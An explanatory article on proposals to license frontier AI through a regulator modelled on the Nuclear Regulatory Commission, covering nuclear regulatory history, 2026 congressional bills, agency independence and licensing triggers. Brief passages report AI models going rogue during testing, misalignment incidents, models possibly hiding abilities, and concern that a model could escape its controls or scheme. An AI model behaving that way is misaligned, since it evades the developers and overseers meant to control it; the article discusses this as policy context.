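# The "NRC for AI": proposals to license frontier AI through a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

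## What an "NRC for AI" would be and who has proposed one

The phrase "NRC for AI" refers to proposals to regulate the most capable AI systems roughly as the United States regulates nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that has licensed and inspected civilian reactors and nuclear materials since 1975. Under most of the proposals, a company could not release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) until a government agency had agreed that it was safe enough. Some would also require approval before a company trained a model or used it internally. Legislators, company heads and safety engineers have drawn the comparison since 2023. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that borrow parts of the nuclear regulatory system, but no federal law yet requires a licence to release an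 AI model.

### How the NRC regulates a reactor

Congress created the NRC when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The agency is run by five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

Federal law requires a company to have an NRC licence to run a reactor. Its application includes a safety analysis, which describes the plant and its site, lists the accidents the plant has to survive, and gives calculations meant to show that it would. NRC engineers review the document, send back questions and may redo some of the calculations. People with a stake in the outcome can contest the application at a hearing. The licence sets conditions, such as which safety equipment must work while the reactor runs, and an operator that cannot meet such a condition in the time allowed must shut the reactor down. The NRC also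 stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at the plant. It can fine the operator and suspend or revoke the licence.

Proposals for AI borrow three parts of this arrangement. The operator needs a licence before it starts, and running without one is an offence even if nobody gets hurt. The operator also has to prove safety, whereas under most other law the government or a victim has to prove harm. Inspections continue for as long as the plant runs.

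None of the three carries over to AI unchanged. A reactor starts up at one known place, but a developer trains a model, uses it internally, releases it and then keeps changing it, so a legislator has to choose which of those steps needs permission. The counterpart of the safety analysis would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The resident inspector's counterpart would be a government employee who works inside the laboratory and can see models before the public does.

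Proposals in the AI debate usually include some of these parts without the others. An agency may test models without any power to license them, or license a company once and seldom inspect it again. So a proposal that invokes the NRC may have only one of its features.

### From the 2023 hearing to Khanna's agency

The best-known use of the comparison was at a May 2023 hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency that would license AI work above a capability threshold and could revoke the licence. Senators and witnesses named both the NRC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as models. When one senator suggested the NRC, Altman agreed that it was a "great analogy", as Reason reported in *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. Gary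 Marcus, an AI researcher turned critic of the industry, preferred the FDA's approval of new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM was more reserved, pointing out that existing law already makes a company liable for discrimination in hiring or lending, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision.

Very few companies could afford to train such models, and Altman and Marcus disagreed about what that would mean for regulation. Altman thought it would help an agency, which could concentrate on a handful of firms. Marcus saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, because a few rich companies could bear the cost of rules that protected them from smaller competitors. Both can be right, since having few licensees makes inspection manageable but also gives each one more influence over the agency. Reason, a libertarian magazine, rejected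 the whole idea, arguing that the NRC had nearly destroyed nuclear power through regulation and so kept dirtier energy in use, though the article did not estimate the size of that harm.

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework for an AI statute. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. This is close to the NRC in outline, but the conditions mostly concern the company's procedures. A developer might meet them all without showing that any given model was safe, whereas a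 reactor operator has to show that its reactor is safe.

The two senators later took a slower route, leaving others to propose licensing requirements in a future report. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before designing a permanent regulator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that a detailed recommendation for federal oversight would be due in Congress within 360 days, and that the options include nationalisation. The bill's text, as reproduced by congress.wiki, requires the plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, based on test findings about matters such as self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI development.

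Altman moved further, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, because a licence that a company needs before it may operate is a form of government approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and describes how politics then shifted until the federal government opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

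OpenAI has since asked for other kinds of regulation. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the blueprint's main requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a gate on government procurement. A company that failed to pass the gate would lose federal customers but could still sell to everyone else. By October Altman had backed a call from Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. In early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of the future, but a company can support a slower pace and common standards while opposing a licence.

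In June 2026 Rep. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, revived the nuclear model by calling for a federal AI agency similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Other House members were then working on a milder bill. Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), reported that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would have licensed auditors rather than AI developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check that they were meeting the bill's transparency requirements.

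### Running a laboratory like a nuclear plant

In October 2026, David Robinson made a different kind of appeal to nuclear power, urging AI companies to learn from the people who run nuclear plants. Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and explained in an essay for The Atlantic why he resigned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson's judgement that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method Robinson thinks no longer works as the systems grow more capable. As evidence, Robinson cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Robinson called for layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot end in disaster, and wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this but other people do.

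This is advice about how a company should operate, and a company could follow it even if no regulator existed. An agency could also license a laboratory that still ran on trial and error, if the licence test were poor. The nuclear industry has both kinds of control. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate one another's practice, and the NRC continued to license and inspect them.

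OpenAI also answered Robinson by describing its own practices. A spokesperson said that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin adds that in the same week the company shelved the launch of a new model in its Astra line after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Internal checks can therefore stop a release, but OpenAI had written the tests and could have launched the model anyway, and a licence would remove that discretion.

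### What the government already reviews

The US government does review new models before release, under agreements and executive action. The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to an article reposted by longform.social (2026), and CAISI said it would evaluate models before deployment and research AI security.

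Days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the developers of "covered frontier models" and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

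One episode gives that argument some support. According to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their advanced hacking abilities. Lieu called the use of export law awkward and cited the episode to promote his own bill, which would require a guaranteed way to shut a model down. A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor has good reason to volunteer for a review. The White House's SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has added to the pressure by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

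This arrangement has some of the force of a nuclear licence but little of the procedure. A reactor applicant can read the rules beforehand, argue its case at a hearing and challenge the agency's decision in court. Outsiders cannot read the AI framework, which is backed by a statute that Congress wrote to control exports. But a developer that declined a voluntary review would break no AI law, and the government would have to find another statute to use against it.

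### The three bills of December 2026

All three bills would write review into law. They also go further than Congress seemed likely to go in the summer. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their draft in July, centered on transparency reports, independent audits and incident reporting, with an emergency authority added. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have had to report on its models and on incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The July text, on the Office of Rep. Trahan's site as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing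 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The bill would still have overridden some state law, and Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised its uniform standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

In September a group of senators was negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

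The December bills keep the power to block and leave stronger state laws in force. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's name on it. Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day (both via Targeted News Service). The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

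| | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the regulator sits | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Approval before release | Yes, under a licensing regime | No licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
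| Who can block a model | The government, including by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government |
| When duties start | No date reported | Emergency halting orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | No date reported |

Only the MONITOR Act has a licence in the NRC's sense. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Whether a developer needs approval or only faces a possible veto matters most when the regulator is slow or undecided. A model that needs a licence then stays unreleased, which gives the developer a strong reason to supply any missing evidence. If officials can only block a release, it goes ahead unless they act in time, and they have to justify stopping it.

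The SAFE draft's inspection rules come closest to nuclear practice. Its evaluators would work for the government, sit inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before public release. Schiff had praised a similar idea in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which called "truly independent monitors" within the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them everywhere. MONITOR nonetheless gives the testing to outside organisations, as FRONTIER does, so the regulator would learn about the models mostly from those organisations' reports.

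The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or limit the inputs to development, and require companies to maintain set levels of human oversight. This power has no obvious nuclear counterpart. Hashim and colleagues read it as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which accompanied the sponsors' outline in November, listed civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

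SAFE is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. All three will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait SAFE's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Some wait may be necessary in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, and a regulator would need such methods before it could hold models to federal safety standards. Until the standards were in force, the Commerce Secretary would rely mainly on the emergency order and would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

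## Separating the regulator from promotion and political control

All three of the December 2026 bills would put AI regulation in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will and is also responsible for promoting American business. Congress once had a single agency both regulate and promote nuclear power. After twenty years it split the two jobs between separate agencies and tried to keep the new regulator out of the president's direct control. Congress could still separate AI regulation from promotion, but limiting the president's control has become much harder since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

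### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in 1946 as the manager of a government monopoly, and Congress opened nuclear power to private companies only in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to Cold War rivalry. The country had no urgent need for atomic electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and in 1953 one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

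Safety came last of the three. AEC officials wanted rules that protected people without scaring companies away, and Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Nobody had enough experience with power reactors to know which rules were unnecessary. The AEC was also under pressure from Congress, where many members of the joint committee that oversaw it thought reactors were being developed too slowly. A bill that would have ordered the agency itself to build six pilot plants narrowly failed in 1956.

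That year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie. The commissioners granted the construction permit despite reservations from the AEC's panel of outside experts. Walker and Wellock treat the case as early evidence that the wish to promote nuclear power could influence the AEC's judgement on safety. The AEC already had five commissioners, so a five-member commission did not protect against this.

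The conflict became hard to ignore during the hearings on emergency core cooling, which ran with breaks from January 1972 to July 1973. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, and a backup system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the emergency water had run out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The AEC issued interim rules that relied heavily on computer calculations and kept licensing plants. At the hearings, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics cross-examined the agency's witnesses, and some engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations.

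The AEC's reactor development division controlled the money for this research and prioritized the breeder reactor. The regulatory staff therefore depended on the promotional side of the agency for the evidence they needed to judge a reactor. The AEC tightened its cooling rules at the end of 1973, when Congress was already considering a plan to break up the agency.

### The 1974 split and Three Mile Island

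President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It gave the AEC's regulatory work to the NRC and the rest, including reactor development, to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*), and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules.

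In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In a 2025 report on nuclear regulation, published with the AI Now Institute, safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf describe how fairly minor equipment failures built up into an accident. The operators had too little information and training to understand what was happening, and they shut off the safety system they most needed.

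President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that October that the NRC, with the organisation, staff and attitudes it then had, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived the split. The NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and paid too little attention to those already running. A similar valve failure had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned from it.

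So separating regulation from promotion was not enough, but it may still have helped, because a combined agency would have had the same faults and a reason to excuse them. The Kemeny Commission also wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could remove, because it thought nobody was clearly in charge. That recommendation weighs against the view that a safety regulator mainly needs independence from the president. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chair more power.

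### What was supposed to keep the NRC independent

Congress relied on five arrangements to protect the agency from outside pressure:

- The commission has five members, so a president or a company has to win over three people to control a decision.
- Members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year. A new president can't normally replace the whole commission at once.
- No more than three members may belong to the same party. This leaves room for members who have no political reason to stay quiet about a bad decision.
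- The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and so may not fire someone over an unwelcome vote.
- Companies that hold or seek licences pay fees that cover most of the budget. Congress then has less reason to save money by cutting safety reviews, though it still sets the budget every year.

None of these stops commissioners from sympathising with the industry, which was closer to what the Kemeny Commission complained about.

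### How the protection weakened, 2024–2025

Congress made the first change itself, with large majorities from both parties. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the civilian use of nuclear energy. The new wording is close to the AEC's old aim, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* page describes as protecting the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". However, the Act did not give the regulator back the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power.

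President Donald Trump went further in February 2025, when he issued an executive order extending White House review of new regulations, through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to independent agencies. On 23 May he signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and run a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also told the agency to review its regulations and cut staff.

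The government argues that nuclear regulation had become an obstacle. The order, published on the White House's site as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, states that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and only a fraction of that number since. It calls abundant energy a matter of national and economic security and names AI among the industries that need the power. Approvals did fall, but the drop doesn't show how much the NRC contributed, because construction costs and weak demand for new plants also kept utilities from applying.

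Guerra and Khlaaf object that the 18-month limit applies even to a design with no safety record. They also defend the radiation standards that Trump's order told the NRC to reconsider. The NRC assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no completely safe level, and therefore requires operators to keep exposure as low as they reasonably can. The order calls this unscientific. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have repeatedly endorsed the assumption and that the White House offered no tested replacement. They accept that cancer risk at low doses is hard to estimate and that published studies conflict, so a review could be reasonable. But the order announced the review's likely conclusion in advance and told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments, which Guerra and Khlaaf think may lack the expertise and have reasons to hurry.

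Their most serious evidence is the Energy Department's reactor pilot programme, whose reactors need the department's authorisation but not an NRC licence. If a company later wants a commercial licence for the same design, the NRC has agreed to concentrate on new risks, such as design changes, instead of reviewing everything again. The department that inherited the AEC's promotional work now makes the first safety judgement on these reactors, which undoes part of the 1974 split without changing the NRC's membership.

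In June 2025 Trump also fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump gave no cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). A White House spokesperson said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson was the first commissioner any president had fired since the NRC opened, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Democrats in Congress called the firing illegal. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors built, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay them. Companies that invest in a reactor for decades have some interest in regulatory decisions that outlast one president.

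### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for the NRC

Trump had also dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not stop a president from firing FTC commissioners at will. The justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which Congress had built most independent agencies.

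Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, and the majority counted all of this as executive power. Roberts added that independent agencies had never been free of politics, because insulation from the president tends to leave them more dependent on Congress. The AEC's history gives that argument some support, since much of the pressure to build reactors faster came from its overseers in Congress.

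The ruling did not strike down the NRC's own removal clause, and the majority said it was not deciding the cases of officials who were not before the Court. But the NRC also writes binding rules, decides licensing cases and fines operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of such commissions without cause, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among them in dissent. A commissioner fired without cause could still sue but would probably lose. The law still provides for the commission, its licensing powers, fixed terms and a limit on how many commissioners can belong to one party.

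Sotomayor pointed out that a president can get round party balance by firing every member of the other party, and can end a fixed term at any time. Regulators may also give in without anyone being fired. In Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman recalls that federal energy regulators resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, and strongly doubts that they would do so again.

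### Commerce, Energy or a new commission

Where an AI regulator is housed therefore affects the president's control over it less than it would have before the ruling. The president could fire a Commerce Secretary, an Energy Secretary or the members of a new AI commission over an unwelcome decision. The options still differ in what other work would be done alongside regulation.

Commerce can start soonest because its CAISI already tests models and has agreements with the main developers. But the department's main job is helping American companies sell their products, and a secretary who wants American models to win foreign customers will have a reason not to declare one unsafe. If CAISI also depends on that secretary for staff and computing, it will be in the same position as the AEC's safety researchers. Congress could reduce the problem by giving CAISI its own budget line and requiring it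 to publish its findings before the secretary acts on them.

Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to join it and hand over information about their models, and could not deploy a system if they refused. The department has the advantage of national laboratories with supercomputers and staff cleared for weapons work, who can judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear bomb. But it also inherited the AEC's promotional role and has taken on a stake in AI. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, one of the May 2025 orders requires the department to treat AI data centres at its facilities as critical defence facilities and to provide sites for reactors to power them.

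The bill reduces this conflict of interest somewhat, since the permanent regulator could be outside the department. But the department would still advise Congress on how strictly to regulate an industry it was helping to build.

A new commission, such as the one Rep. Khanna has called for, could have safety as its only job. *Slaughter* leaves that part of the 1974 reform intact, and it is the best remaining argument for a separate body. A commission would also make political interference easier to see, because the public notices when a president fires a commissioner but may never learn that a secretary overruled a testing office. But setting one up would take time. The president would have to nominate members, the Senate would have to confirm them, and the agency would have to hire scarce specialists while new models kept coming out. Many of those specialists would come from CAISI or the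 companies, and the NRC's first years suggest that they would bring their old assumptions with them.

### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) sketches such a body in sixteen short notes. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He contrasts the NRC with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose single head answers to the president, and favours five members and a chair, arguing that a group deliberates more and brings in more views. The Kemeny Commission's complaint about divided responsibility applies to this design too, though a strong chair would partly address it.

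Sunstein also sees a good argument for independence, to reduce political pressure, but thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress still has the power to grant it. The proposed substitute is a public promise by the president to remove members only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce this promise. It might make firing a member politically harder, but not for a president who had not made it.

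Most of the other notes concern the commission's powers. It would investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties. Courts could review its rules and penalties, and it might generally have to weigh costs and benefits when making rules. It could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably also with court review, and exchange information with similar bodies abroad. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, in classified and public versions. It might also have to consult the Defense and State Departments and OMB in certain cases. Consulting Defense makes sense because AI has military uses, but consulting OMB would give the White House another way to influence the commission's decisions, which fits badly with the aim of reducing political pressure.

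Sunstein is undecided on two important points for an NRC for AI: whether the commission would license AI systems and whether AI companies would pay for it. Sunstein writes that each "might" happen but that this is not clear. Without licensing, the commission would resemble the NRC but lack its main power.

### Safeguards that Congress can still write into law

Other protections remain besides a promise from the president. The Congressional Research Service lists several that *Slaughter* does not appear to affect, starting with Senate confirmation. A president who fires a commissioner still needs the Senate's agreement to install a permanent replacement.

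Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present before the commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, with no more than three held by one party, and needed four votes to license a model. If the president fired both members of the other party, the remaining three could not license anything until the Senate confirmed a fourth member. The law would have to require four votes even when seats were vacant. If it instead required four-fifths of the sitting members, the remaining three could license a model by voting unanimously.

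This works only where a model needs approval before release. If the commission could only block models, as under the SAFE and FRONTIER bills, the same voting rule would help a president who wanted no regulation, because a commission without enough members could not block anything. An AI statute could require four votes to approve a model but let two members, or the chair alone, halt one in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules of this kind can leave an agency slow or unable to act. If that happened to a licensing body, safe models would be delayed too, and Congress would come under pressure to drop the rule.

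Congress can also still require the commission to publish its evidence, explain its decisions and defend them in court. Developers will sue when the commission refuses them a licence, but not when it grants one under pressure from the White House, so outsiders would need a right to contest approvals, as people affected by a reactor can at the NRC.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that Congress gave independent agencies broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not fully control them. Now that presidents do control these agencies, a president would probably veto any bill to take the powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by simple majority. This is a reason to define the test for an AI licence tightly in the statute, because a vague power to withhold approval from unsafe models would also let a president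 punish a developer for other reasons.

The people who run the tests also need protection from arbitrary dismissal. Civil service law gives most of them this protection, but Gorsuch notes that in 2026 the government moved to exempt tens of thousands more positions. Congress could write job protection for model evaluators into an AI statute, though the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may raise doubts about civil service protections in general.

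A bolder design would separate testing from licensing. The majority distinguished executive power from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", and left open whether Congress may protect officials who hold only the latter from being fired at will. A board that tested models and published the results, but could not approve or block the models, might therefore qualify for that protection. A president could still ignore its findings, but would have to do so in public. No court has approved such a board since the ruling, and Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

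## Deciding what needs a licence and what the applicant must prove

Everyone agrees on what a reactor is, so the Atomic Energy Act can require a licence to build or run one. An AI statute would have to define which models need a licence, specify when the developer must have it, and set a standard of proof for systems that nobody fully understands.

### What a reactor applicant has to show

Under the NRC's traditional process, a company applies twice. It files a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit, then a final report on the completed design to get an operating licence. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both at once.

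For each accident in the report, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, the company assumes that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time, calculates what happens to the fuel, and compares the result with a limit in the regulations. After a pipe break, the metal tubes around the fuel may get no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), a limit the AEC set when it tightened its cooling rules in 1973. NRC staff check the report against a published review plan and write their conclusions in a safety evaluation. A standing committee of outside experts gives its own opinion.

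To grant the licence, the NRC must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't define the phrase, but in 1987 a federal appeals court held that it does not mean zero risk. The court also held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate, but may consider it when requiring more than adequate protection. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it meets the regulations, which the agency and its predecessor built up over decades.

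An AI agency that borrowed the phrase would start without those regulations, so its officials would have to decide case by case what counts as adequate. This is another reason for Congress to write at least some of the test into the statute.

### The British safety case

Proposals for AI often ask for a safety case, which is used mainly by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The NRC has detailed rules, and an American applicant mostly has to show that it has met them. The British regulator sets broad goals, above all a legal duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and the operator must argue in the safety case that its plant meets them. The operator must also explain why further safety measures would cost far more than they were worth.

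The British method suits AI better for now, because nobody knows enough to write the equivalent of the 2,200°F limit. But it lets the applicant choose the argument, so the regulator needs staff who can spot what the applicant left out. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. A 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the plane was safe.

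AI companies have begun to write something similar voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an account of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. A reviewer can challenge each piece of evidence separately. Anthropic also admits that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

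### Khlaaf's case for the proof without the licence

Some people want AI companies to prove safety as nuclear operators do, but without a licence. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an essay for TIME, Khlaaf (2023) saw no scientific basis for predicting how or when human-level AI might emerge, if it ever does, and treated extinction as an unproven hypothesis. By contrast, scientists had studied the dangers of nuclear weapons in detail since the Manhattan Project. But Khlaaf argued that if AI companies compare their products to nuclear weapons, they should accept the standards that nuclear operators must meet. Altman had instead proposed licences for powerful future models, while complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones.

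The essay relies on a principle of safety engineering, that small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators therefore examine every part of a plant, down to the concrete. As a software example, Khlaaf cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which the essay traces to a tiny timing bug. On this view, a company that cannot prevent its current models from discriminating or helping with cyberattacks is badly prepared to control anything more dangerous.

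People who fear loss of control, such as MIRI's researchers, emphasise that an accident could be enormous and irreversible, which is a reason to require permission before anyone builds the system. Khlaaf emphasises the engineering and would apply the nuclear comparison to high-risk uses of AI that already exist. A regulator following Khlaaf's approach might examine a medical chatbot's data and error rates, while one concerned with loss of control would ask whether a laboratory's strongest model could escape its controls, even if no customer had ever used it.

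The evidence on loss of control has changed since 2023. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a recent wave of misalignment incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. These small failures of control don't show that AI could cause extinction, but by Khlaaf's own principle a regulator should worry that they could combine into larger ones.

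Khlaaf objects to a general licence because AI runs on ordinary hardware and software. A scheme that tried to cover all of it would also cover much of computing and reserve basic tools for a privileged few. This argument is strong against a broad definition of AI but weaker against a licence that applies to a handful of developers.

### Choosing a trigger

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to administer. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the figure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set the threshold for its reporting duties at 10^26 operations.

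That threshold now looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

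Congress could choose a lower number but would have to keep lowering it. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 in three years to cover models of the same ability. Many more companies could afford to train at that level, so the agency would have more applicants.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more dangerous while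 its pretraining loss stayed the same.

A capability trigger is tied more directly to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and test for them. For biological weapons, testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps.

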